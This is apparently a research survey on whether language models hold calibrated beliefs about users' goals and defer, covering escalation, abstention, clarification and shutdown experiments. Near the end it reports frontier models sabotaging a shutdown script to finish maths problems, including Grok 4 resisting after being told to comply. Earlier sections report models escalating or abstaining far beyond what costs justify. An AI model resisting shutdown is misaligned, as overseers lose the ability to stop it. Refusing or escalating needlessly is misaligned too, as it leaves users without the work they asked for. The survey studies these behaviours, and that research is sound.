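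The argument describes a network that perfectly minimizes the loss, and Ortega and colleagues call the assumption that training finds one "very strong". It requires enough network capacity, enough data and successful optimization. On inputs unlike the training data, the network's output depends on how it happens to generalize. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) reports that every network tested performed worse on sequences longer than those in training, and describes this as a signature of learned amortized inference. Pretraining text also doesn't come sorted into tasks with known goals. Ortega and colleagues show that the same kind of learning can arise spontaneously from one long stream of data, but then designers can't easily control what the network learns.

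### What small networks learned

Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from each step to the next, to predict tosses of coins with unknown biases. If every bias is equally likely, the best estimate of the probability that the next toss is heads, after $n$ tosses with $h$ heads, is $(h+1)/(n+2)$, so an ideal predictor needs to remember only how many heads and tails it has seen. When plotted, the trained network's memory formed a lattice that closely resembled the grid of possible counts, though no one had programmed the network to count.

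In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks. In a bandit task, an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. All the tasks were simple enough to solve exactly. Networks trained on 20-step episodes had predictions and winnings almost indistinguishable from those of the ideal Bayesian agent.

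They also compared the internal states of each trained network and its Bayesian counterpart. They trained a small network to translate one agent's states into the other's, then checked whether the translated states produced the same outputs. Translating from the trained network to the Bayesian agent worked well. The reverse sometimes failed, probably because the trained network retains more information than it needs. For example, it may be in different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, while an ideal Bayesian agent is in the same state after both.

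In the bandit tasks, the states of even untrained networks translated well. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network retains a record of its inputs, from which a translator can compute the rest. The information needed to compute a belief can therefore be present in activations before the network has learned to use it, and only a comparison of outputs shows whether the network does use it. These experiments strongly support the theory for small networks, with at most 256 units per layer. Mikulik and colleagues caution that in more complex tasks the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, or training may not converge to it.

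### Different beliefs behind one prediction

Even if a network's predictions match the ideal ones, they don't reveal what it believes. Suppose Rob predicts with 60% probability that Alice will take the expensive hotel. Rob might be 60% sure that she has a settled preference for it. Or Rob might be certain that she has no settled preference and takes the expensive hotel on a random 60% of her trips. The prediction is the same in both cases, but asking Alice what she prefers is useful only if she has a preference to report. Statisticians call uncertainty that more evidence could remove epistemic and the rest aleatoric, and the argument for deference requires epistemic uncertainty.

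The two beliefs lead to different predictions over several trips. If Alice has a settled preference, Rob can predict her next choice from one expensive booking, whereas if she chooses at random the probability stays at 60%. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, use this difference to recover a transformer's belief from its output, without the probes that other researchers use to find beliefs in activations. They let the model continue a sequence many times and estimate the hidden quantity from each completed sequence. In one test the model received 32 binary digits, five of them ones. The distribution of the share of ones across the completed sequences closely matched the exact Bayesian posterior.

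Their larger experiments show that a trained transformer's belief can differ from the one log loss favours. They trained transformers on a limited set of tasks from a much wider family. With few tasks in the set, the recovered belief covered only those tasks. As the set grew, the belief moved toward covering the whole family, even though the training data still contained only the chosen tasks. At intermediate sizes, the belief widened toward the whole family early in training and later narrowed to the tasks in the set. If beliefs about users' goals behave the same way, a model trained on varied requests could recognize a goal that no one in its training data had, but longer training might remove this ability.

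The method is reliable only if the model's continuations satisfy certain statistical conditions, which are hard to verify. The recovered belief matched neither reference on unfamiliar regression problems, and Aswadi and colleagues could not tell whether the model or the method caused the mismatch. They also don't know whether the method works on large language models.

### One belief, three policies

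Suppose Rob's belief is correct and purely epistemic, with a 60% chance that Alice wants the expensive hotel and a 40% chance that she wants the cheap one. Booking the hotel she wants is worth 10, and booking the other is worth −5. Asking her lowers the payoff by 1 but reveals which hotel she wants. On average, booking the expensive hotel is then worth $0.6\times10-0.4\times5=4$, booking the cheap one is worth 1, and asking first is worth $10-1=9$. What Rob does with this belief depends on how its designers trained it.

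| Training | What Rob does | Average value to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the whole conversation | Asks, then books the right hotel | 9 |
| Reward for a single turn | Books the expensive hotel | 4 |
| Imitation of informed travel agents, who ask one time in ten | Asks 10% of the time, books the expensive hotel 54% and the cheap one 36% | 3.4 |

If the reward covers the whole conversation, Rob should ask whenever the more likely goal has a probability below 14/15, or about 93%. Mikulik and colleagues trained bandit agents this way on a small scale. The reward covered all 20 steps, and the agents learned to balance trying uncertain machines against using the one that looked best.

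Single-turn training ends the episode as soon as Rob asks. The question scores −1 because Rob can't go on to make the booking that would have made up for the penalty. Booking the more likely hotel scores at least 2.5, even when the odds are 50/50, so Rob never asks, however uncertain it is. Preference training that compares single replies would have a similar effect if raters preferred attempts at the task to questions about it.

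Rob, the imitator, copies travel agents who already know what each client wants but sometimes ask anyway, perhaps out of politeness. Rob is trained to minimize log loss, so it learns to make each move as often as they do. When it doesn't ask, it books each hotel with probability equal to its belief that the client wants that hotel, which is worth $0.6\times4+0.4\times1=2.8$ on average. It asks 10% of the time, and asking is worth 9, so its overall average is $0.1\times9+0.9\times2.8=3.42$. Ortega and colleagues note that such an agent is optimal as a predictor of experts but not as a decision-maker.

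The imitator's questions also don't indicate how uncertain it is, since it would ask 10% of the time regardless of whether it was 50% or 99% sure. If the agents had known only what Rob knows and had asked when unsure, imitating them would have taught Rob to ask when unsure too. So how a model learns to behave from human text depends on how much the writers knew compared with what the model can see.

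An explicit design separates these choices, so an engineer can keep the posterior and replace the rule that turns it into action. A trained network produces both from the same weights, and a perfect belief is compatible with any of the three rows in the table.

### When a model takes its own guess as evidence

Imitating better-informed people also causes errors after the model's first move. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call one such error self-delusion, and illustrate it in *Shaking the foundations* (2021) with a game in which one box holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it, so anyone watching can infer the prize's location from the expert's choice. A model trained on records of the game learns this inference. When the model has to choose without knowing, it picks a box at random, treats its own choice as if the expert had made it,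 and becomes certain that the prize is there, although the correct probability is still one half.

The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, which carries no information about a hidden fact that the model didn't know when it acted:

$$P(\theta\mid a)\propto P(a\mid\theta)P(\theta), \qquad P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=P(\theta).$$

The model can still learn from the consequences of its action, such as a frog in the box or a complaint from Alice.

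Less reliable experts weaken the delusion without removing it. *Shaking the foundations* gives an example with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best, then plays one and wins nothing. It should treat its play as an intervention and lower its estimate for that machine to about 8%. If it treats the play as the expert's instead, it raises the estimate to 33% despite the loss. The deluded imitator settled on a wrong machine in two of three illustrative 20-round runs. An imitator that treated its actions as interventions explored more and moved toward the best machine in all three.

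A model that treats its own statements as evidence can give too little weight to a correction. Suppose Rob has learned from travel agents who name the right hotel nine times out of ten, and has written twice that it will book the expensive one. Alice replies that she wants the cheap one, in words that someone who wants the cheap hotel is 19 times as likely to use as someone who wants the expensive one. If Rob started with a 60% probability that she wants the expensive hotel, her reply should lower it to 7%. If Rob also counts its own two statements as expert testimony, the probability is still 86% after her reply. This calculation exaggerates the effect by treating the statements as independent, but counting only one of them still leaves the probability at 42%.

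The problem is small when the user's messages reveal the goal clearly and largest when they are ambiguous, which is also when deference matters most. *Shaking the foundations* proposes "counterfactual teaching" to prevent it. The model acts, then an expert who knows the hidden goal shows what they would have done, and training adjusts the model's prediction toward that answer. The conversation then continues from the model's own action. Recordings of experts are not enough in general, because they can't show what the expert would have done after the model's mistake.

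This analysis predates current chat assistants. Chat formats mark which turns the model wrote, so a network could learn to discount its own statements. Reinforcement learning on a model's own conversations gives it examples to learn this from. Fine-tuning on ideal replies by people who knew the user's goal would instead encourage it to give its own statements more weight.

### Tests of coherent updating

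Falck, Wang and Holmes looked for a different kind of unearned confidence. If Rob imagines Alice's possible answers and updates on each one, the average of the updated beliefs, weighted by how likely Rob thinks each answer is, must equal the belief Rob started with. Otherwise Rob could change its expectations by talking to itself. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested language models for this requirement, known as the martingale property. For a series of observations $Z_1, Z_2, \ldots$ it says that

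$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid Z_{1:n})$$

for every $k$. Given the same data, the forecast for the next observation must equal the forecast for a later one, averaged over whatever the model might generate in between. Bayesian updating implies this whenever the order of the observations carries no information. A model can satisfy it and still have the wrong prior.

They gave models synthetic data, let them generate more, and compared the results with the range expected from a Bayesian model.

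| Data | Observations supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Binary draws with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of a one | 50 | Mostly within range over 25 further draws, with GPT-4 the main exception; more violations over 100 |
| Numbers from a normal distribution | 100 | Clear violations over 50 further draws in all models except GPT-3.5, which deviated in other set-ups |
| Sentences about patients with or without a symptom and a disease | 80 | Violations over 40 further patients in both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

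In a separate check, uncertainty in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than Bayesian inference would predict as the models received more data, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had little data. Falck and colleagues conclude that learning from examples in the prompt is not Bayesian in these models.

That conclusion is right for exact Bayesian inference, but it doesn't rule out a useful approximation. Small errors accumulate when a model generates a long sequence. A 1% chance of going wrong at each step gives a 22% chance of an error within 25 steps and 63% within 100, so Falck and colleagues restricted most of their tests to short sequences. They also tested older models, such as GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, on data unlike a user's request.

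Later tests limit the finding. *Position* (2025) finds that when transformers are trained on data from a known prior, their predictions become slightly too narrow over the first few generated steps and then stabilize. These networks meet the conditions of the log-loss argument much better than a chatbot does, so early drift doesn't require anything peculiar to language models.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, found a similar pattern in ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer the same question repeatedly, with each new answer conditioned on the earlier ones, and measured the exact probability of each option. Llama's average probabilities on a commonsense benchmark drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Supplying a few independently drawn answers at the start reduced the drift, as did fine-tuning that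 pulled the model's early predictions toward its later ones.

A model that stopped contradicting itself could have settled on a wrong belief. On the commonsense benchmark, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% of the time when Kim and colleagues took its answer from the repeated sequence without supplied answers.

The important case for deference is a model that reasons at length about what the user wants before deciding whether to ask. Reasoning may legitimately reveal implications of the user's message that the model had missed, but it shouldn't move the model's belief in a predictable direction. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures this by estimating a coefficient for how well a model's starting belief predicts the change in that belief. The coefficient is zero for a Bayesian reasoner. If Rob's reasoning regularly takes it from 60% to 95%, it has passed the 93%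 threshold at which asking stops being worthwhile, even though it has heard nothing from Alice.

### What preference training and reinforcement learning do to calibration

Log loss trains a network to output 60% when the frequency is 60%, but reward for choosing well does not. If Rob books the expensive hotel with probability $p$ and the cheap one otherwise, the average single-turn reward is $4p+1(1-p)=1+3p$, which is highest at $p=1$. Training on this reward makes Rob book the expensive hotel every time, so its output probability is 100% for a goal that is 60% likely.

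Developers often soften this effect by adding a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the divergence between the new and old policies, the best policy multiplies each original probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the action's average reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Starting from 60/40, Rob would book the expensive hotel 80% of the time at $\lambda=3$ and 97% at $\lambda=1$, so its output probability no longer measures its belief in either case.

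The belief could survive inside the network, but its precision depends on what the reward makes useful. Under single-turn reward, Rob's best action depends only on which hotel is more likely, so the reward doesn't preserve the difference between 60% and 90%. Under whole-conversation reward, it also depends on whether the probability is above 93%. Training that scored Rob's stated probabilities by log loss would reward exact calibration, although Rob would still have to learn to act on those probabilities.

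Some of the evidence fits this account but does not isolate the cause. Falck and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 model in their binary experiments. They suggest instruction tuning, which is further training to follow users' requests, as a possible reason, but these models differ in many other ways. Kim and colleagues measured the calibration of an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 11 percentage points on the commonsense benchmark, 13 on science questions and 25 on a small general-knowledge test. The researchers give no figures for the model before tuning, so it is unclear how much of this error post-training caused.

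They also show that further training can change calibration in either direction. With one supplied answer, fine-tuning for consistency reduced calibration error on the general-knowledge test from 25 points to 12 but raised it on the science questions from 13 to 19. With five supplied answers, it reduced the error on all three benchmarks. Consistency training uses the model's own later answers as its target, so it cannot directly detect when those answers are wrong.

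Changing the training can also produce caution that a calibrated belief would not. An agent that maximizes expected reward ignores how widely outcomes vary, and treats a guess in an unfamiliar situation like a well-tested probability. Ortega and colleagues suggest making the agent sensitive to risk by choosing training tasks according to how well it performs on them. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) reports that, in simple decision experiments, modified training made agents sensitive both to risk and to gaps in their own knowledge.

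## Experiments on whether models act or ask when unsure

Researchers can test parts of the off-switch argument on a language model without looking inside it. They give the model a decision, let it pass the decision to a person, and vary how sure the model should be. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju ran a direct version of this test on eight models in *Act or Escalate?* (2026), using large datasets of recorded human decisions. They use "escalation" to mean handing a decision to a person instead of carrying it out.

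### The escalation threshold

Suppose a model's prediction is right with probability $p$. If the model acts and is wrong, the person pays an error cost $c_w$. If it escalates, the person pays a smaller cost $c_\ell$ for the time spent deciding. Correct actions cost nothing, so acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)c_w$, and escalating is cheaper whenever

$$p < 1-\frac{c_\ell}{c_w} = 1-\frac{1}{R},$$

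where $R$ is the cost of an error divided by the cost of an escalation. If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, the threshold is 75%. The 14/15 threshold at which Rob should stop asking Alice comes from the same formula. Booking the wrong hotel instead of the right one loses 15 and asking loses 1, so $R$ is 15.

The formula assumes that the person always decides correctly and that the model's estimate of $p$ is accurate. If the threshold is 75% and the model overestimates its accuracy by 10 points, it starts acting at a true accuracy of 65%. A wrong action is four times as bad as an escalation at this threshold, so acting at 65% is on average $0.35\times4=1.4$ times as bad as escalating. A well-calibrated model with a threshold of 65% would behave the same way, so a model's actions alone don't show whether it is overconfident or just willing to take risks. DosSantos DiSorbo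 and Ju dealt with this by telling the models how accurate a prediction was likely to be.

### Eight models and recorded human decisions

Each prompt described a real case and asked the model to predict whether a hotel guest had kept or cancelled a booking, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether crowdworkers had labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, or which of two films a viewer had rated higher. The recorded decision counted as the right answer. Most prompts also included an accuracy signal, a sentence on how well a simple statistical rule predicted similar cases. One signal was that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.

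In the first turn of the test, the model gave a prediction with a one-sentence reason. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. The baseline prompts didn't mention costs.

All eight models escalated less as predictive accuracy rose, although the decline was uneven for several of them. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's results to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. The table shows this implicit threshold and the cost ratio that would make it optimal.

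| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100% means the fitted line is still above one half at perfect accuracy, which no cost ratio can justify. Neither model size nor architecture predicted the threshold.

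Models show similar differences on factual questions. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B were about equally accurate on one set of questions (64% and 65%). When they could decline to answer, GPT-4o declined 72% of the time and Qwen 9%.

The downward slope fits the prediction that deference rises with uncertainty and the prediction about expected value equally well, because $p$ determines both quantities in a yes-or-no task. As $p$ rises from 50% toward 100%, the outcome becomes less uncertain and acting becomes more valuable. Separating the two would require cases with the same expected value but different spreads, such as a hotel worth exactly 10 and one worth anywhere from −40 to 60. The design also couldn't test whether models defer less to error-prone people, because the human decision was correct by definition.

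The differences between thresholds are harder to reconcile with the theory. Two agents with the same belief may rationally act differently if they face different costs, but these models received the same kinds of prompts, which specified no costs. Each model either assumed its own costs or tended to escalate for reasons that had little to do with costs. The models also had to guess what a lender or a film viewer had done, whereas the off-switch game requires uncertainty about what the person giving the task wants.

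### How confident the models were

To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy signal and found the accuracy level at which the model had earlier escalated at the same rate. For example, if a model escalated 40% of cases without the signal, and had also escalated 40% when the signal gave its accuracy as 80%, they put its estimate at 80%.

By this measure, 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%) were overconfident. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while average accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its accuracy of 78%, but only because its errors cancelled out. Its self-estimate was 38 points too low in one group of loan cases and 27 points too high in one group of Wikipedia comments.

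A model's confidence didn't predict its threshold. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, 97%, but still escalated most of the time, while GPT-5-mini had a fairly modest one and the lowest threshold. This matters for the off-switch argument because making a model less confident may do little if its threshold is very low.

These self-estimates are inferred from behaviour, so they aren't an independent measurement of a belief. They are valid only if removing the signal changes nothing except the model's estimate of its own accuracy. They are also unreliable where a curve is nearly flat. If escalation falls by only 2 points for every 10 points of accuracy, a sampling error of about 3 points, which is ordinary with 250 cases, shifts the self-estimate by 15 points.

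Results on another dataset suggest that the subject of a decision can affect escalation more than the model's chance of being right. The dataset comes from the Moral Machine, a survey in which people chose whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. Six models escalated between 68% and 98% of these cases with the accuracy signal, and removing it made little difference for most of them. Qwen3.5-397B predicted the human choice correctly 70% of the time but escalated 93% of cases, far more than its threshold on the other datasets would suggest. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju interpret the high rates as appropriate uncertainty about ethical dilemmas, but the models may simply have learned that machines should leave life-and-death choices to people.

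### Stating the costs, reasoning and fine-tuning

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, and measured how often each made the lower-cost choice. They also varied how much the models reasoned before answering, by switching on extended thinking for Qwen3.5-9B and raising GPT-5-mini's reasoning setting from minimal to medium.

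| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it could also reason about them. With reasoning alone, the model predicted better but escalated less, so its score stayed about the same. GPT-5-mini improved with either change and improved most with both. The reasoning runs used 50 cases per condition instead of 250, so their figures are less precise.

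Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on written calculations worked much better. Each calculation copied the accuracy from the signal, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio $R$, and compared the result with 1. With an accuracy of 91% and $R=4$, for example, the expected cost of acting is $0.09\times4=0.36$ times that of escalating, so the model should act. After training on three of the datasets with $R$ from 2 to 50, the model made the optimal choice at least 98% of the time on each. It scored 100% on the film ratings, which weren't in its training data.

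Without the accuracy signal, the score fell from 100% to about 84% on the hotel and loan data. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

Even 84% overstates how well the fine-tuned model judged individual cases. A model that always assumed 80% accuracy would act when the cost ratio $R$ was 2 or 4 and escalate when it was 8 or more. Those choices are usually right when $R$ is very low or very high. At $R=4$, where the right choice depends on the case, the fine-tuned model scored between 48% and 68%. It had learned to apply a probability stated in the prompt but not to estimate one itself.

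### Responding to the model's own uncertainty

The off-switch argument requires a model to respond to its own uncertainty without a prompt stating it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested for this with factual multiple-choice questions. They first had GPT-4o answer 1,000 questions with four options each and recorded the probability it gave to each chosen answer. They adjusted these probabilities for overconfidence using separate questions. They then asked the same 1,000 questions with a fifth option to abstain.

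GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted when it would abstain far better than the difficulty or wording of the questions did. A 10-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and the model abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%. That figure is partly a product of the prompt, which encouraged caution and included the statements that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

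Kumaran and colleagues then tested whether low confidence causes abstention, using Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could change. They computed the difference between its activations on high- and low-confidence questions, then added that difference to its activations while it responded to new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed most strongly toward low confidence and 7.0% when pushed most strongly toward high confidence.

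This is better evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't cleanly isolate confidence. They defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the direction they added may have encoded a tendency to abstain as well as how sure the model was of its answer. Their estimate that 67% of the effect came from redistributed confidence has the same problem, because that measure also included the probability of abstaining.

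Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found much less sensitivity when they varied the stakes. Their prompts offered one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer. The optimal confidence threshold for answering is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is the escalation threshold with $R=1+\lambda$. This is about 91% at a penalty of 10 and 99% at a penalty of 100.

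The models kept answering almost everything as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 51%. At penalties of 10 or more, it made the choice implied by its stated confidence only 19% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues describe these models as knowing that they are uncertain but failing to act on it. This description is too generous on the hardest questions, where the models' stated confidence was still far above their accuracy. But GPT-5-nano's estimate of 51%, though overconfident, was low enough that it should have abstained when the penalty was large. When the researchers used the optimal rule and each model's stated confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain, GPT-5-nano's average score (scaled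 by the penalty) rose from −0.69 to almost zero.

The two sets of results are compatible. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, a model's confidence affected which questions it skipped under fixed instructions. Models also abstained more when told to abstain below a given confidence level, although Gemma did so reliably only after the researchers rewrote the prompt. Wang and colleagues gave models a penalty instead of a threshold, so the models had to work out the threshold and then compare their confidence with it.

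Reasoning doesn't seem to be enough to make models follow the optimal rule. DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode followed it only 12% of the time at high penalties, the lowest rate of the ten models. In *Act or Escalate?*, reasoning helped a great deal when the prompt stated the costs, but the prompt also gave the accuracy. This suggests that models have trouble using their own uncertainty in a cost calculation, though the experiments used different models and tasks.

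### Asking what an ambiguous request means

*Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) used a simple game to test models' confidence about what someone means, which is different from confidence in a fact. A model saw three coloured grids and read a person's description of one, such as "Middle square is dark purple." It then had to choose the grid the person meant. The grids were clearly different in the easy rounds and similar in the hard ones.

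They first ran each round five times and used agreement between the answers to measure confidence. They then added an instruction for the model to ask a question when uncertain. The results below come from about 480 rounds.

| Model | Accuracy without asking | Rounds where it asked | Original accuracy on those rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 91% | 13% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 77% | 24% | 78% |
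| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53% | 0% | – |

GPT-5-mini asked in 6% of easy rounds and 17% of harder ones. Its questions were mostly about rounds where it had been less accurate. Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked as often in easy rounds as in hard ones. In this sample, its questions weren't concentrated on rounds it had got wrong, though they were somewhat better targeted on the full dataset. The smaller Qwen model almost never asked, even though it was wrong nearly half the time.

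One of the researchers answered all 116 questions from Qwen2.5-VL-72B in the sample, only 42% of which were relevant to the task. The model's accuracy on the rounds where it asked fell from 78% to 74% after it received the answers, a difference of about four rounds that could easily be chance. The answers therefore did not measurably improve the model's decisions, though it became slightly more confident.

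Other models recognize ambiguity when asked about it, but rarely raise it themselves. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models on 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly labelled 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, no model sought clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

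The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because many models also labelled clear questions as ambiguous. A wrong guess at a trivia question also does little harm, and if it does no more harm than an extra question would, the optimal policy is never to ask. Even so, passages of background text made the models less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous.

### Vague instructions and look-alike options

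In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) varied ambiguity more systematically with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In their puzzle, a person sees a target pattern and tells the model which of 24 pieces to place. The researchers rewrote recorded instructions at several levels of detail, from over-specified to vague. They also asked the models to give each piece a probability, and measured how spread out these probabilities were.

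Vaguer instructions made all three models less certain and less accurate. From the clearest instructions to the vaguest, the error rate rose from 0% to 77%, and the models' uncertainty grew from the equivalent of about four equally likely pieces to about sixteen. Each step toward vagueness also reduced the share of turns on which the models placed a piece, by about 24 percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 and by 9 for GPT-4.1. This matches the prediction that deference rises with uncertainty about what the person wants, and the uncertainty here is about what she means.

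The match disappeared when the ambiguity came from the available pieces. Poelitz and colleagues kept the instruction the same but replaced distinct pieces with ones that resembled the target. Accuracy fell by 12 to 25 points per step, but the models withheld hardly any more moves than before, and their stated probabilities spread out only slightly. With images of the board, a model's top-rated piece changed on 38% of turns, usually to one of the look-alikes, and the model was almost as confident in the new piece as it had been in the old one.

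So a model like these might detect that Alice's request for "somewhere nice" was vague, but if she named the Grand Hotel in a city with two Grand Hotels, it might pick one without detecting the ambiguity.

The models also sometimes withheld a move without asking for clarification. With images, GPT-5 asked on 16.7% of turns, the newest model, GPT-5.5, on 6.2%, and GPT-4.1 on 3.5%. GPT-5 asked about twice as often on turns where the original AI player had chosen the wrong piece as on other turns. With written descriptions of the board, it asked more overall, but no longer reliably more often on those turns.

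In longer tasks, an agent may discover only partway through that its instructions are incomplete. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, tests this with coding and database tasks that have missing, ambiguous or contradictory requirements. No frontier model regained more than a fraction of the performance it had with full information. Some agents never noticed a gap, while others noticed their uncertainty and still made mistakes. Training a 32-billion-parameter model with rewards for well-chosen questions improved both its questions and its results, including in a domain it hadn't trained on.

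*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes clarification, where the agent seeks information but keeps control, from deferral, where it gives up the decision. Questions like these are a form of clarification. Neth's confident Rob, for instance, would ask but not defer.

### Leaving important decisions to the user

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measured asking and deferring separately. GPT-4.1 wrote 500 test messages for each of six behaviours that support a user's control over their own life. OpenAI's o3 scored the replies by deducting points for specified faults.

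In the "Defer Important Decisions" test, a user asks the model to make a major life choice for them, such as whether to quit a job. The user promises to act on the answer and gives reasons why the model should decide, such as stress. The test doesn't offer the model the option of handing the decision back, so the model has to resist the request on its own initiative.

The average score for 25 models was 39%. Averages by developer were 60% for Anthropic, 43% for Google, 30% for Meta, 26% for OpenAI and 18% for xAI. Individual models ranged from 2% for GPT-4.1-mini to 81% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A typical reply expressed some hesitation but still recommended a choice.

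Another test measured whether models asked for crucial information that a user had left out. Across the 25 models, scores for asking and deferring were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.02. Grok 4 scored 78% on asking and 14% on deferring, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 9% on asking and 81% on deferring. If one general sensitivity to uncertainty about the user drove both behaviours, models that did well on one test should have tended to do well on the other.

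Instructions had a large effect on how much models deferred. Sturgeon and colleagues tested nine models from 2026 with two system prompts, which are standing instructions from a developer. One told the model to support the user's autonomy and not take control of important decisions. The other told it to follow requests directly and efficiently. On average, models scored 30 points higher on deferring with the autonomy prompt. The gap was 51 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

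The user's message gave the models the same information about the user's goals under both prompts, so most of this change must come from a different policy, not a different belief. Uncertainty may still play a part, since the test never varies how clear the user's wishes are. It is also debatable whether a high score is deference in the off-switch game's sense, because the user has explicitly asked the model to decide. A model that hands the choice back is refusing that instruction in order to leave the user in control.

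### How people respond to a model's doubts

A model that signals doubt protects people only if they can use the signal. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded moves from the puzzle and asked whether they would accept each one or step in. The participants couldn't see the board in most conditions. With the model's original messages, they accepted 78% of wrong moves and 79% of right ones, so the messages didn't help them tell the two apart.

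| Message | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 79% |
| With an exact description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| With description, and doubt added to about half the wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| With description, and doubt added when the model's own uncertainty was high | 50% | 60% |

Expressions of doubt helped people a great deal when the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put them. When the model's own stated probabilities determined where they appeared, people rejected many more right moves but only a few more wrong ones, and did worse overall than with a description alone. On the turns in this study, those probabilities were no better than chance at separating right moves from wrong ones. A model that acts on poorly calibrated beliefs can therefore make oversight worse, even when it reports its doubts faithfully.

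Participants could choose to undo a move, but they were judging recordings, so no model had to accept the correction. The experiments on escalation and abstention also don't show whether a model would accept correction. Their prompts offered deferring as an option, and a model that chose it gave up nothing it was working toward. None of these experiments had a person stop a model that had already decided to act.

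## Experiments on shutdown and correction

Shutdown is a harder test of deference than escalation, because the model has already started work and has to leave it unfinished. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports the best-known experiment, in which several leading models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. The script differed from a human veto in a way that matters to the off-switch argument, so the result may be weaker evidence against that argument than it seems.

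### The maths problems and the shutdown script

Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems in a sandbox, an isolated computer that the models operated by typing commands. A model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of this command would run a script that shut the model down. The model could run the command and accept the shutdown, or it could tamper with the script and carry on. It counted as resisting if it answered later problems.

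Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When Schlatter and colleagues then told the models in the user prompt to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they added that this applied even if shutdown interfered with the current task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% only when they wrote that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

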